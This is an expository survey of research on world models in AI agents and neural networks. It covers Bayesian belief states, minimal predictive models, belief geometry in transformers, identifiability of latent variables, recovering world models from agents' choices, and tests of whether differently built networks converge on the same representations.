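The robot in the first ring kept a list of the cells where it might be. If it also knows how likely the different cells are, it can keep a belief state b instead, which assigns a probability b(x) to every world state x. After an action u and a reading y, it calculates a new belief:

b'(x') = P(y | x') Σₓ P(x' | x, u) b(x) / Z

The sum gives the probability of each state the action may have taken the robot to. Multiplying by P(y | x') gives more weight to states that fit the new reading, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new belief depends on the earlier history only through the old belief, so belief states are sufficient, as Sakcak and colleagues point out.

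Suppose the robot in the first ring begins with a probability of 1/4 for each cell. If it reads "wall", cells 2, 3 and 4 each get 1/3. If it then takes a step and reads "wall" again, cells 3 and 4 each get 1/2. After another step and a third "wall" reading, cell 4 has a probability of 1.

The robot's beliefs become more complicated if its wheels slip. Suppose each step fails with probability 0.1 and the robot does not notice. When it reads "door", it still knows it is in cell 1, and when it next reads "wall", it must be in cell 2. After a second wall, it is in cell 3 with probability 0.9 and in cell 2 with probability 0.1. After a third wall, the probabilities for cells 2, 3 and 4 are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. After a fourth, they are about 0.004, 0.10 and 0.90. Each further wall produces a belief the robot has not had since the last door, so a world of four cells can produce infinitely many belief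 states.

### The smallest predictive model

The two-cell and four-cell models of the second ring are both perfect, so an agent's readings do not determine a single model of the world. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) show in *AI in a vat* that the readings do determine a single model of a more limited kind. They want to build simulated environments for testing AI agents before deployment, and to leave out everything that makes no difference to the agent. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which could not tell that it had no body if a computer sent it the right signals.

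They define an agent's interface as the probability of each sequence of readings given each sequence of actions, and a world model as any hidden process that produces the interface. In one of their examples, a robot can shuffle a deck of cards or move the top card to the back, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A deck of 13 cards has 13! arrangements, about 6.2 billion, but this robot can't tell apart cards of the same color.

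Rosas and colleagues suggest that the robot only needs to count the red and black cards since the last shuffle, which takes about 13² states. That is enough to predict the next colour during the first pass through the deck. But after 13 cards, the same cards repeat in the same order, so the robot also needs to remember the order of the colours. There are at most 16,382 colour sequences of 1 to 13 cards, still far fewer than 6.2 billion.

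Rosas and colleagues find the smallest model of this kind for any interface by grouping the agent's histories. Two histories belong in the same group if they give the same probabilities of future readings for every future sequence of actions. These groups are the states of the epsilon-transducer, a construction from computational mechanics, the study of what structure is needed to predict a process. For the first ring without slipping, the transducer has seven states. Four are for a robot that knows its cell, two for a robot that has read only one or two walls, and one for a robot that has read nothing yet. For the second ring, it has three states: nothing read yet, door and wall.

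A model is predictive if its state contains no information about future readings beyond what the agent's history contains. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging the states that make the same predictions reduces every predictive model of an interface to the epsilon-transducer. The main step of the proof is that if a predictive model is in state s after history h, then s and h must give the same predictions, since otherwise s would contain extra information. Merging states that make the same predictions therefore gives the same groups as merging histories that do.

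One agent might explain its readings with a ring of doors and walls, and another with a lamp that goes on and off. If both have the same interface and predict as well as their histories allow, their beliefs have the same structure, apart from the parts that don't affect their predictions.

The result applies only to predictive models. In the ring with slipping wheels, the robot's true cell contains information about the next reading that no history can fully supply, so the four-cell model is not predictive. It is also far smaller than the epsilon-transducer, which has infinitely many states here because each additional wall reading changes the chance that a door comes next. An agent can store the four-cell map, but it cannot look up which cell it is in and has to calculate a belief about that instead.

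Non-predictive models of the same interface can also differ from one another, even when no more of their states can be merged. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest one. They can always reduce a finite model to its minimum size if they allow negative "probabilities", but the reduced model is hard to interpret because nobody can simulate a world that enters a state with probability −0.1.

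The epsilon-transducer is therefore a standard for agents that predict everything they can. The wall-following robot, which needed only one bit per reading, would do its job while falling far short of that standard.

### Belief states in trained networks

The theorem does not show that a system trained on ordinary prediction will come close to this standard. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models. They trained each network to predict the next symbol in sequences from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol with every move. The networks received only the symbols, but the experimenters knew the process and could calculate the correct belief state after every sequence.

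They then looked for these beliefs in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer's layers add to in turn at each position in the sequence. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that come closest to the correct probabilities.

One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal. The residual stream consisted of 64 numbers, and the regression found a plane in this 64-dimensional space where the network's states formed nearly the same fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

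A flexible enough regression might find a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the correct beliefs to different sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

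A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer of this process can have 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. A network that tracked only the next bit would not need to distinguish these states. But distances between the network's states closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had retained distinctions that would matter only later. A robot in the first ring has the same reason to distinguish cell 1 from cell 2, although both lead to a wall.

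For this process, the regression found the beliefs only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer. The final layer only has to produce the next prediction, so before that layer the network can drop distinctions that don't affect the prediction.

These experiments show that the information is present in a form that is easy to read out, but not how the network computes it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network carries out anything like the belief update. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit problem perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear form. Good prediction therefore does not require the linear form, which training happened to produce.

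*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the experiments to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state forward. The paper also used two processes that no finite-state hidden Markov model can produce. One can be described compactly with a single quantum bit, and the other has a compact description that goes beyond quantum theory. In both, a short list of numbers replaces a belief over infinitely many states.

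Trained transformers and recurrent networks both arranged their internal states according to these compact descriptions, while untrained networks fit them poorly. The networks ran on ordinary computers, but they could use such descriptions because their internal states are lists of real numbers, which do not have to be probabilities. *AI in a vat* describes a similar reduction using negative probabilities, but these networks arrived at the smaller description through training.

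*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) cites these findings and gives the formula behind them. The probability of any future after a given history is

P(future | history) = η T 1

where η is a row of numbers that depends only on the history, T is a matrix that depends only on the future, and 1 is a fixed column. A network that has η therefore needs only weighted sums to obtain the probability of any future, which may be part of the reason why the beliefs are so easy to find with linear regression.

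The hidden Markov models in the 2024 experiments had three to five states, and the networks received symbols but took no actions. The results are good evidence that training a network to predict the next symbol can produce belief states, but they do not establish that a large language model has such states about the world its texts describe.

### Same hardware, different models

Two robots of the same make can hold different beliefs because their histories differ. In the first ring, a robot that has just passed the door knows that it is in cell 2. An identical robot switched on next to it knows only that it is in cell 2, 3 or 4. They agree again after two more steps. With the boxes, the difference lasts longer. A robot that has pushed one of them knows which is heavy, but a robot that has only watched will not find out until it pushes one too. Likewise, two copies of a trained network have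 the same weights but form different belief states when they read different sequences.

Starting beliefs can have a permanent effect. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two possible starting states w and w' change with the history as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(history | w) / P(history | w')

If w and w' are sensorily equivalent, the fraction is always 1, so the odds never change. Suppose one robot enters the second ring believing that cell 1 is nine times as likely as cell 3 to be its starting point, and another considers them equally likely. They will still disagree after a million steps, although they predict the same readings. The epsilon-transducer leaves out this disagreement because it has no effect on any prediction.

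If the states are not equivalent, the readings can correct a mistaken starting belief, unless that belief gives the true state a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a robot in the first ring started in cell 2 but is certain that it did not. After three walls, every cell has probability zero, so Z is zero and the update rule gives no answer. The robot can continue only if it revises its starting belief.

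A starting belief can also keep an agent from collecting the evidence against it. A robot that is sure both boxes are light has no reason to test them, while an identical robot that is unsure may push one and find out.

Memory limits also affect what agents can distinguish, and what an agent stores matters as well as how much. In the first ring, a robot that keeps its last two readings can never tell cell 3 from cell 4, while one that keeps three always knows its cell after its first three readings. In a ring of 1,000 cells with a single door, a robot that stores its readings needs the last 999 to always know its cell, but one that counts its steps since the door needs only ten bits.

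Trained networks face a similar limit. Shai and colleagues expect that a transformer can predict a process as well as possible only if its residual stream has at least as many dimensions as the smallest model of the process has states. Natural language and even board games would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has. If a network represents beliefs about them, it must compress those beliefs, and Shai and colleagues leave open which distinctions it keeps.

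## What architecture and training decide when the data are the same

When a network cannot store its full beliefs, the data do not determine which distinctions it drops or how it arranges those it keeps. Two learners can therefore predict the same readings equally well with different internal variables, and the differences may only become apparent on a new task.

### Two models of the same pictures

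Suppose a robot's camera takes pictures of blocks that vary in size and brightness. Let s be a block's deviation from the average size and b its deviation from the average brightness, and suppose that s and b are independent standard normal variables, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The robot receives only the pictures, so s and b are latent variables in its model, which means that it has to infer them. A second robot's model uses these variables instead:

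u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The joint density of s and b is exp(−(s² + b²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on s² + b². Since u² + v² = s² + b², the new variables are also independent and standard normal. The second robot can calculate the size as (u − v)/√2 and the brightness as (u + v)/√2, so it can predict the same picture. Both models give every possible picture the same probability, so more pictures cannot distinguish the models.

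A block that is one unit larger than average and of average brightness is (1, 0) in the first model and about (0.71, −0.71) in the second. If the block grows, one number changes in the first model and two change in the second. Other angles of rotation also work, so there are infinitely many such models.

In a disentangled representation, a change in one underlying factor changes only one variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the difficulty extends beyond normal variables. For any two or more independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on all the old ones but the joint distribution stays the same. With uniform variables, for example, one can stretch each into a normal variable, rotate the axes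 and then reverse the stretching. A method that learns from unlabelled pictures therefore cannot find the true factors unless it has built-in assumptions that favour them and fit the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, here ten, and reconstructs the image from them. All the networks had the same architecture. They compared six training objectives meant to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training.

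On average, the objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Networks with the same data, architecture and objective could therefore learn quite different variables. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the disentangled networks without labels.

### Assumptions that single out the variables

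Latent variables are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together determine them, apart from minor changes such as their order and scale. Locatello and colleagues cite a theorem by Comon (1994) for readings that are weighted sums of independent latent variables that are not normally distributed. Suppose s and b are uniform between −1 and 1. When u reaches its maximum of √2, both s and b must be 1, so v must be 0. Therefore u and v are not independent, and a learner that requires independent variables can reject them. This test fails if the readings can be any nonlinear function of the latent variables, because the stretching trick then works again.

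Changes over time can help a learner choose between size and brightness and the mixtures u and v, even when the variables are normally distributed. Suppose that a block's size has a correlation of 0.9 with its size one moment later, and that the same correlation for brightness is 0.1. The correlation between u now and v one moment later is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, so u helps to predict v, while size and brightness don't help to predict each other. A learner that assumes each variable evolves independently can therefore prefer size and brightness to u and v. This method would not work if size and brightness had the same correlation over time.

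Locatello and colleagues also suggest giving the learner groups of related examples. For instance, somebody could tell the robot that two pictures show blocks of the same size. In that case s is the same for both, while u and v change with the brightness.

They also suggest letting the learner act. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, cite a result that an agent needs examples of transitions between states, not just observations of separate states, to learn a representation that mirrors the symmetries of the world. For instance, a robot that can dim a lamp can change a block's brightness without changing its size.

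However, the second robot could predict the effect of the lamp perfectly by changing both u and v. Its model is worse only under the additional assumption that the learner prefers each action to change as few variables as possible. The theory that Dean and colleagues start from also requires that the agent can undo every action, but their own framework extends it to irreversible actions.

### Inductive bias

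A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others from limited data. Suppose a robot in the corridor of four tiles with alternating colours has found that tiles 1 and 3 are slippery and tile 2 is not. If all 16 possible patterns of slippery tiles are equally likely, no learner can predict tile 4 better than a coin toss. This is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible function.

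A robot that groups tiles by colour will expect tile 4 to be dry, like tile 2, while one that goes by the nearest tile will expect it to be slippery, like tile 3. The first robot will do better if the paint makes the floor slippery, and the second may do better if there is a leak at one end of the corridor.

According to Dean and colleagues, engineers can build in such preferences through the architecture, the training data or the objective. For example, a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image, so it responds to a shape the same way wherever it appears. Training a different kind of network on shifted copies of each image encourages the same behaviour, as does an objective that penalises different responses to the copies.

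### Testing what a network carries over to new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses inductive bias to test whether a network has learned a particular world model, defined as a mapping from inputs to states. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board, and several lists can lead to the same board.

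In their probe, they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled examples. They then look at its predictions for other inputs, and repeat this with 100 sets of labels. There is no single correct answer for a state that was not among the examples, so they measure how the predictions for different inputs are related:

- R = P(same prediction | same state)
- D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

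A network that gives every input the same label gets a perfect R score but a poor D score. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They compared five architectures on Othello and on a simpler problem, in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Once trained to predict the next move, the networks ranked a legal move first in every case on the line and in over 99% of cases in Othello. The table gives the probe scores without and with this training.

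| Architecture | Line, R | Line, D | Othello, R | Othello, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM (recurrent, with gated memory) | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba (state-space model) | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
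| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, the transformer did worst on both scores after training, even though it predicted the next move as well as the others. Architecture therefore made a difference that did not show up in the original task.

Networks were more likely to wrongly treat two states alike if both allowed the same next moves. This is true of positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line and of many pairs of Othello boards. For the transformer on Othello, D was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones.

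This need not conflict with the finding of Shai and colleagues that transformers retain distinctions that matter only later, because a network may hold a distinction without using it to generalise. Their regression tested whether a network's internal state contains the information, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on it when learning something new.

It is less clear how well the probe predicts performance on useful tasks. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to judge which player had more pieces on the board. Earlier training on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy on this task from 75% to 96% without improving either of its probe scores. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between probe scores and performance on three such tasks, but give only the size of the correlations, not their direction.

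### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues ran a related test in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its one-step-ahead mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on thousands of simulated systems with one planet each and searched for a formula that linked its predictions to the masses and the distance. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search returned a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),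 which does not contain the distance.

Such a search returns a formula even for erratic predictions, so the network may not be computing cosines. But the same search recovered Newton's formula in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. They also cite an earlier project that recovered the law from a network trained on orbits, whose architecture had Newton's laws of motion built in.

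In a small additional test, three commercial language models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, with no mention that the numbers were forces. Most of their force predictions for the other positions were poor, although their training text had included plenty of physics. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Agents that succeed with inaccurate models

A test from 2026 found a similar gap in agents that act. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call an agent's world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Its internal state z must determine the true state of the environment, and its predicted next internal state must equal the one it forms after actually taking the action:

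f̂(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}

Here f̂ is the learned dynamics and a_t is the action. A model that uses u and v can be as faithful as one that uses s and b, because the definition covers distinctions and predictions but not the choice of variables.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a jointed arm. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn from reward, could score well even when their internal predictions became inaccurate after a few steps. Predictions were worse when the agents received camera images than when they received the true positions and velocities. One reason was that a single image does not show velocity, and the agents estimated it badly.

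When TD-MPC2 planned from camera images using only its internal dynamics, without the parts trained to predict reward and choose actions, its performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply. Those parts had therefore been compensating for the inaccurate dynamics. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward on a task had no significant correlation (−0.11) with the accuracy of the internal predictions.

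### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* is about an agent's choices, whichever parts of the agent produce them. The proof gives a procedure for recovering the environment's transition probabilities from those choices.

Suppose the robot in the ring of four cells can see which cell it is in and can step or wait. Its wheels sometimes slip, so a step from cell 1 reaches cell 2 with probability P. An outsider who wants to know P gives the robot an either-or goal. If the robot starts by waiting, it succeeds when at most k of its next ten steps from cell 1 reach cell 2. If it starts by stepping, it succeeds when more than k of the next ten do. The robot cannot influence how often it slips, so its best strategy is to start with the action that commits it to the more likely outcome.

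The outsider repeats this for every k from 0 to 10 and records only the first action. If P = 0.9, the chance of more than eight successes is 0.74, so a good robot starts by stepping when k = 8. The chance of at most nine successes is 0.65, so it starts by waiting when k = 9. The switch shows that the median number of successes is nine, which puts P near 0.9. The same procedure works for every other state, action and next state.

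An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Let n be the largest number of subgoals in the goals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error of the recovered probability P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 if n = 101 and at most 0.0045 if n = 10,001. For rare transitions, an agent's error may still be large relative to the probability. For P = 0.001, n = 101 and the same δ, the formula allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability.

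The procedure does not examine the agent's internals, so it applies to any architecture but cannot show whether the agent uses a model to plan. It also requires goals with more than one step. An agent whose only goal is to be in cell 2 at the next moment needs to know only that stepping is better than waiting, which is true whether a step works nine times in ten or once in ten. The paper proves that the choices of an agent with only one-step goals place no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

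Real agents may not meet the competence assumption for every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed some goals completely, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Goals about states and goals about readings

Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the agent observes the full state. Their results differ because they state the agent's goals differently.

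*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps goals about the true states and allows agents to act at random. If δ is below 1/2, an outsider can still recover the transition probabilities, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. This holds even if the agent's sensor always gives the same reading.

Cifuentes explains that this odd result arises because an agent can achieve such a goal without detecting that it has. The robot needs a good estimate of P only to choose its first action, after which it can move at random until it has made ten attempts from cell 1. But a robot with a constant reading could not have learned P from its sensor, so someone would have had to build that estimate in. If the goals were about readings instead, the robot could achieve them as well as possible without any information about the environment.

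*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals in which the agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to certain readings. Yes-or-no bets reveal little, since an agent should bet "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore also lets the agent choose between betting on the readings and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance of winning at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals its probability for the readings. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 1/400, or a typical error of at most 0.05.

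This procedure recovers predictions, but not the hidden dynamics behind them. A robot in the ring with two doors could predict correctly every time with either the two-cell or the four-cell model.

Betting well also requires memory. In the ring with one door, another wall follows "door, wall" and the door follows "wall, wall, wall", but a robot that remembers only its latest reading has to make the same bet in both cases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise studies agents that observe only their own trajectories, so any world model they have must be in their memory.

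Nayebi proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the bets require, their memories group histories in the same way. The labels for these groups can still differ, as they can with the smallest predictive model. The result also doesn't settle distinctions that no bet tests.

### Why good predictions did not lead to the law

The orbit experiment is compatible with the theorem on general agents, because the experiment tested how a network learns a new task, while the theorem applies only to agents already competent at many goals. The network had learned to predict positions well, but when it had to generalise from limited data about forces, its inductive bias did not favour Newton's law. The theorem does not guarantee what even a competent agent will learn next.

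Of the three meanings of "model", the theorem on general agents therefore concerns predictions, and Nayebi's extension adds the distinctions between histories that those predictions require. Vafa and colleagues' probe concerns distinctions in a narrower sense, those a network uses when it learns something new. Locatello and colleagues' result concerns internal variables, which even perfect predictions do not determine. A robot that uses u and v internally would make the same choices as one that uses size and brightness, so no outsider could tell from those choices which variables it has.

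## Whether differently built systems arrive at the same representation

An agent's choices do not reveal its internal variables. Researchers can compare the variables inside trained networks directly, but they disagree about what these comparisons show. The case for a more limited kind of agreement is clearer. Agents with very different sensors can each work out how many dimensions space has.

### Counting the dimensions of space

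*Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) showed how an agent could find the dimension of physical space without knowing what its inputs and outputs mean. The agent receives one long list of numbers from its sensors and sends another to its muscles, and it works out the dimension from the way the sensor readings change.

The idea goes back to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. If a lamp moves to the right, a viewer can restore the original view by also moving to the right, but no movement will restore it if the lamp changes colour. Changes that an agent can cancel by moving therefore carry information about space.

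The agent can count these changes without recognising them as movements. Let p be the number of independent ways in which its readings can change when only the agent moves, e the number when only its surroundings move, and b the number when both move. If either kind of movement can produce a certain change, p and e both include it, but b includes it only once. For small movements, the number of such shared changes is therefore

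d = p + e − b

Suppose a robot can slide along a rail and adjust its camera's aperture. Two lamps can also slide along the rail, independently of each other. The robot has three readings: the position of each lamp relative to itself, and the brightness of the picture, which depends only on the aperture. Moving left changes the readings by (1, 1, 0), and opening the aperture changes them by (0, 0, 1), so p = 2. Moving one lamp or the other to the right changes them by (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), so e = 2. Together, these movements can change all three readings independently, so b = 3 and d = 1. The shared change is (1, 1, 0), which also occurs when both lamps move right by the same distance.

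A space of n dimensions allows n(n + 1)/2 independent rigid movements, which is one on a line, three in a plane (two shifts and a turn) and six in ordinary space (three shifts and three turns). An agent that finds six such movements (d = 6) can conclude that its space has three dimensions.

The result does not depend on how the sensors encode the world. If somebody replaced the robot's readings with their sums and differences, the changes would look different, but p, e and b would stay the same.

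Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rat's head in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*. The head had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. A random matrix mixed these 90 signals into 300 numbers. Another turned 300 motor numbers into 16 settings, six for the position and orientation of the head and five for each eye. The algorithm found that changing these settings altered the sensory input in p = 14 independent ways rather than 16, because the pupil and eyelids of each eye both affect only how much light enters. Moving nine light sources in three dimensions each gave e = 27. The two sets of changes combined gave b = 35, so the number of dimensions they shared was d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. When the algorithm issued the commands for the shared changes, the head moved as a rigid whole.

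The method works only if every change in the surroundings changes the agent's readings while the agent keeps still, and if the agent's body can make the relevant movements. The agent counts only the dimensions in which it can move. For example, the robot on the rail would still find d = 1 if the lamps could move in all three dimensions, because d cannot exceed p and the aperture does not imitate any movement of the lamps.

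The agent must also detect when its surroundings are still. *Acquisition of a space representation by a naive agent* (Le Clec'H, Gas and O'Regan, 2016) describes a simulated agent with a foot that moves its whole body and a retina that moves inside the body. The agent tests for stillness by stepping away and back. If its original sensor reading does not return, something else has moved. It learned which of its own movements cancel which shifts of the lights around it, and these movements combine in the same way as the shifts do. When its retina had too few cells, its representation of space had defects.

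Earlier versions of the method relied on linear approximations, which work only for small movements. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) reports a simulation that works with movements of realistic size, but leaves tests on real robots to future work. *Discovering space* (2018) goes beyond counting dimensions and asks how an agent could learn which positions are close together and the distances between positions.

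According to *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (O'Regan, 2013), an agent could arrive at the notion of space even if physical space did not exist, as long as it could cancel some sensory changes by moving. The formula fits this view because it uses only readings and commands. A brain in a vat would also arrive at d = 6 if a computer fed it the right signals.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

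Two agents can both arrive at six with quite different internal variables. But Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the networks learn from images, text or other data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

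Their argument starts from an idealised world in which every event produces one image and one text. Some events often occur together, such as the appearance of a dog and of a lead. Suppose training makes the representations of two observations more similar the more often they occur together. In the ideal case, the similarity between the representations of a and b then equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

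where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If dogs and leads each appear 10% of the time and both appear 5% of the time, this is log(0.05/0.01) = log 5, or about 1.6. The probabilities are the same for images as for texts, so a network trained on either would end up with the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues also gave three reasons why real networks should approach this ideal as they grow. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find these representations, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

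The idealised argument assumes that observations lose no information about the events behind them. The corridor of four tiles shows what can happen when they do. If each robot represents a tile by the robot's latest reading, tile 1 is most similar to tile 3 for a robot with the colour sensor and to tile 2 for a robot with the light sensor. Taking more single readings will not bring the two representations closer.

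Movement can help each robot distinguish tiles that give the same reading. If the robot with the colour sensor tries to step left from tile 1, it hits the wall and the colour stays the same, but if it steps left from tile 3, the colour changes. The robot with the light sensor can tell tile 1 from tile 2 by stepping right, because only the step from tile 2 takes it into the light. So the assumption can hold for histories of readings and actions even when it fails for single readings.

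Networks that learn from still pictures or captions do not have this option. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that a picture can have many captions and a caption can fit many pictures. Text captures little of a picture's texture and spatial detail, and pictures do not encode negation. Huh and colleagues expected such losses to limit convergence but left open how much this would matter.

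### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare two networks by giving them matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and comparing how each network arranges them. Comparing the networks' variables one by one would reveal little, because the networks may encode the same thing differently. The robots that described blocks by size and brightness or by the mixtures u and v would score perfectly on this comparison, because rotating the axes does not change the distances between blocks.

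For each item, nearest-neighbour overlap compares the k closest other items in one network's representation with the k closest in the other's. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all pairs of items. For each network, one subtracts the average representation and then enters the dot product of every pair of items in a table K. The score is

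CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Here ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. If each system represents each input as a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers.

Suppose an image model arranges four dogs mainly by pose and a text model arranges them mainly by breed:

| Item | Image model | Text model |
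|---|---|---|
| Standing poodle | 0 | 0 |
| Standing terrier | 1 | 3 |
| Sitting poodle | 3 | 1 |
| Sitting terrier | 4 | 4 |

Four cats follow the same pattern with 100 added to every number. CKA is above 0.999 because the gap between dogs and cats is much larger than the distances within each group. But no animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 0 for k = 1. For k = 3 the overlap is 1, because each animal's three nearest neighbours are the other three animals of its species.

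Two models can also agree on every item's nearest neighbour and still have a low CKA. Suppose an image model places a dog, a wolf, a car, a van, an oak and an elm at 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11, while a text model swaps the vehicles and the trees, with the oak and elm at 5 and 6 and the car and van at 10 and 11. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1, but CKA is only 0.26.

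Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, which they measured on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia with k set to 10. The more capable a language model was, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of a vision model. They found only a weak trend with CKA. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the overlap test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap was 0.135, well above the chance level of about 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1.

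### How much similarity is due to chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger networks can look more alike merely because of their size. One reason is that CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. When both networks have the same effective number of dimensions, the chance level of CKA is approximately that number divided by the number of items. With 1,024 items, this gives about 0.05 for 50 dimensions and 0.39 for 400. The chance level of neighbour overlap, with k neighbours per item and m items, is k/(m − 1), regardless of the networks' size.

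The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that they no longer match the pictures, and computing the highest score each time. They then set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below c. For example, a CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

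Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed that networks converge on which items are close to one another but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

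Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. When it uses the highest score over all layers, its threshold follows the layers with the highest chance level, which are not necessarily the ones that match best. If this chance level grows faster with model size than the highest real score, a rising trend can turn into a falling one. They measured the average rank correlation between CKA and size in four families of language models:

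| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only middle layers or only last layers, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that convergence in CKA remains an open question.

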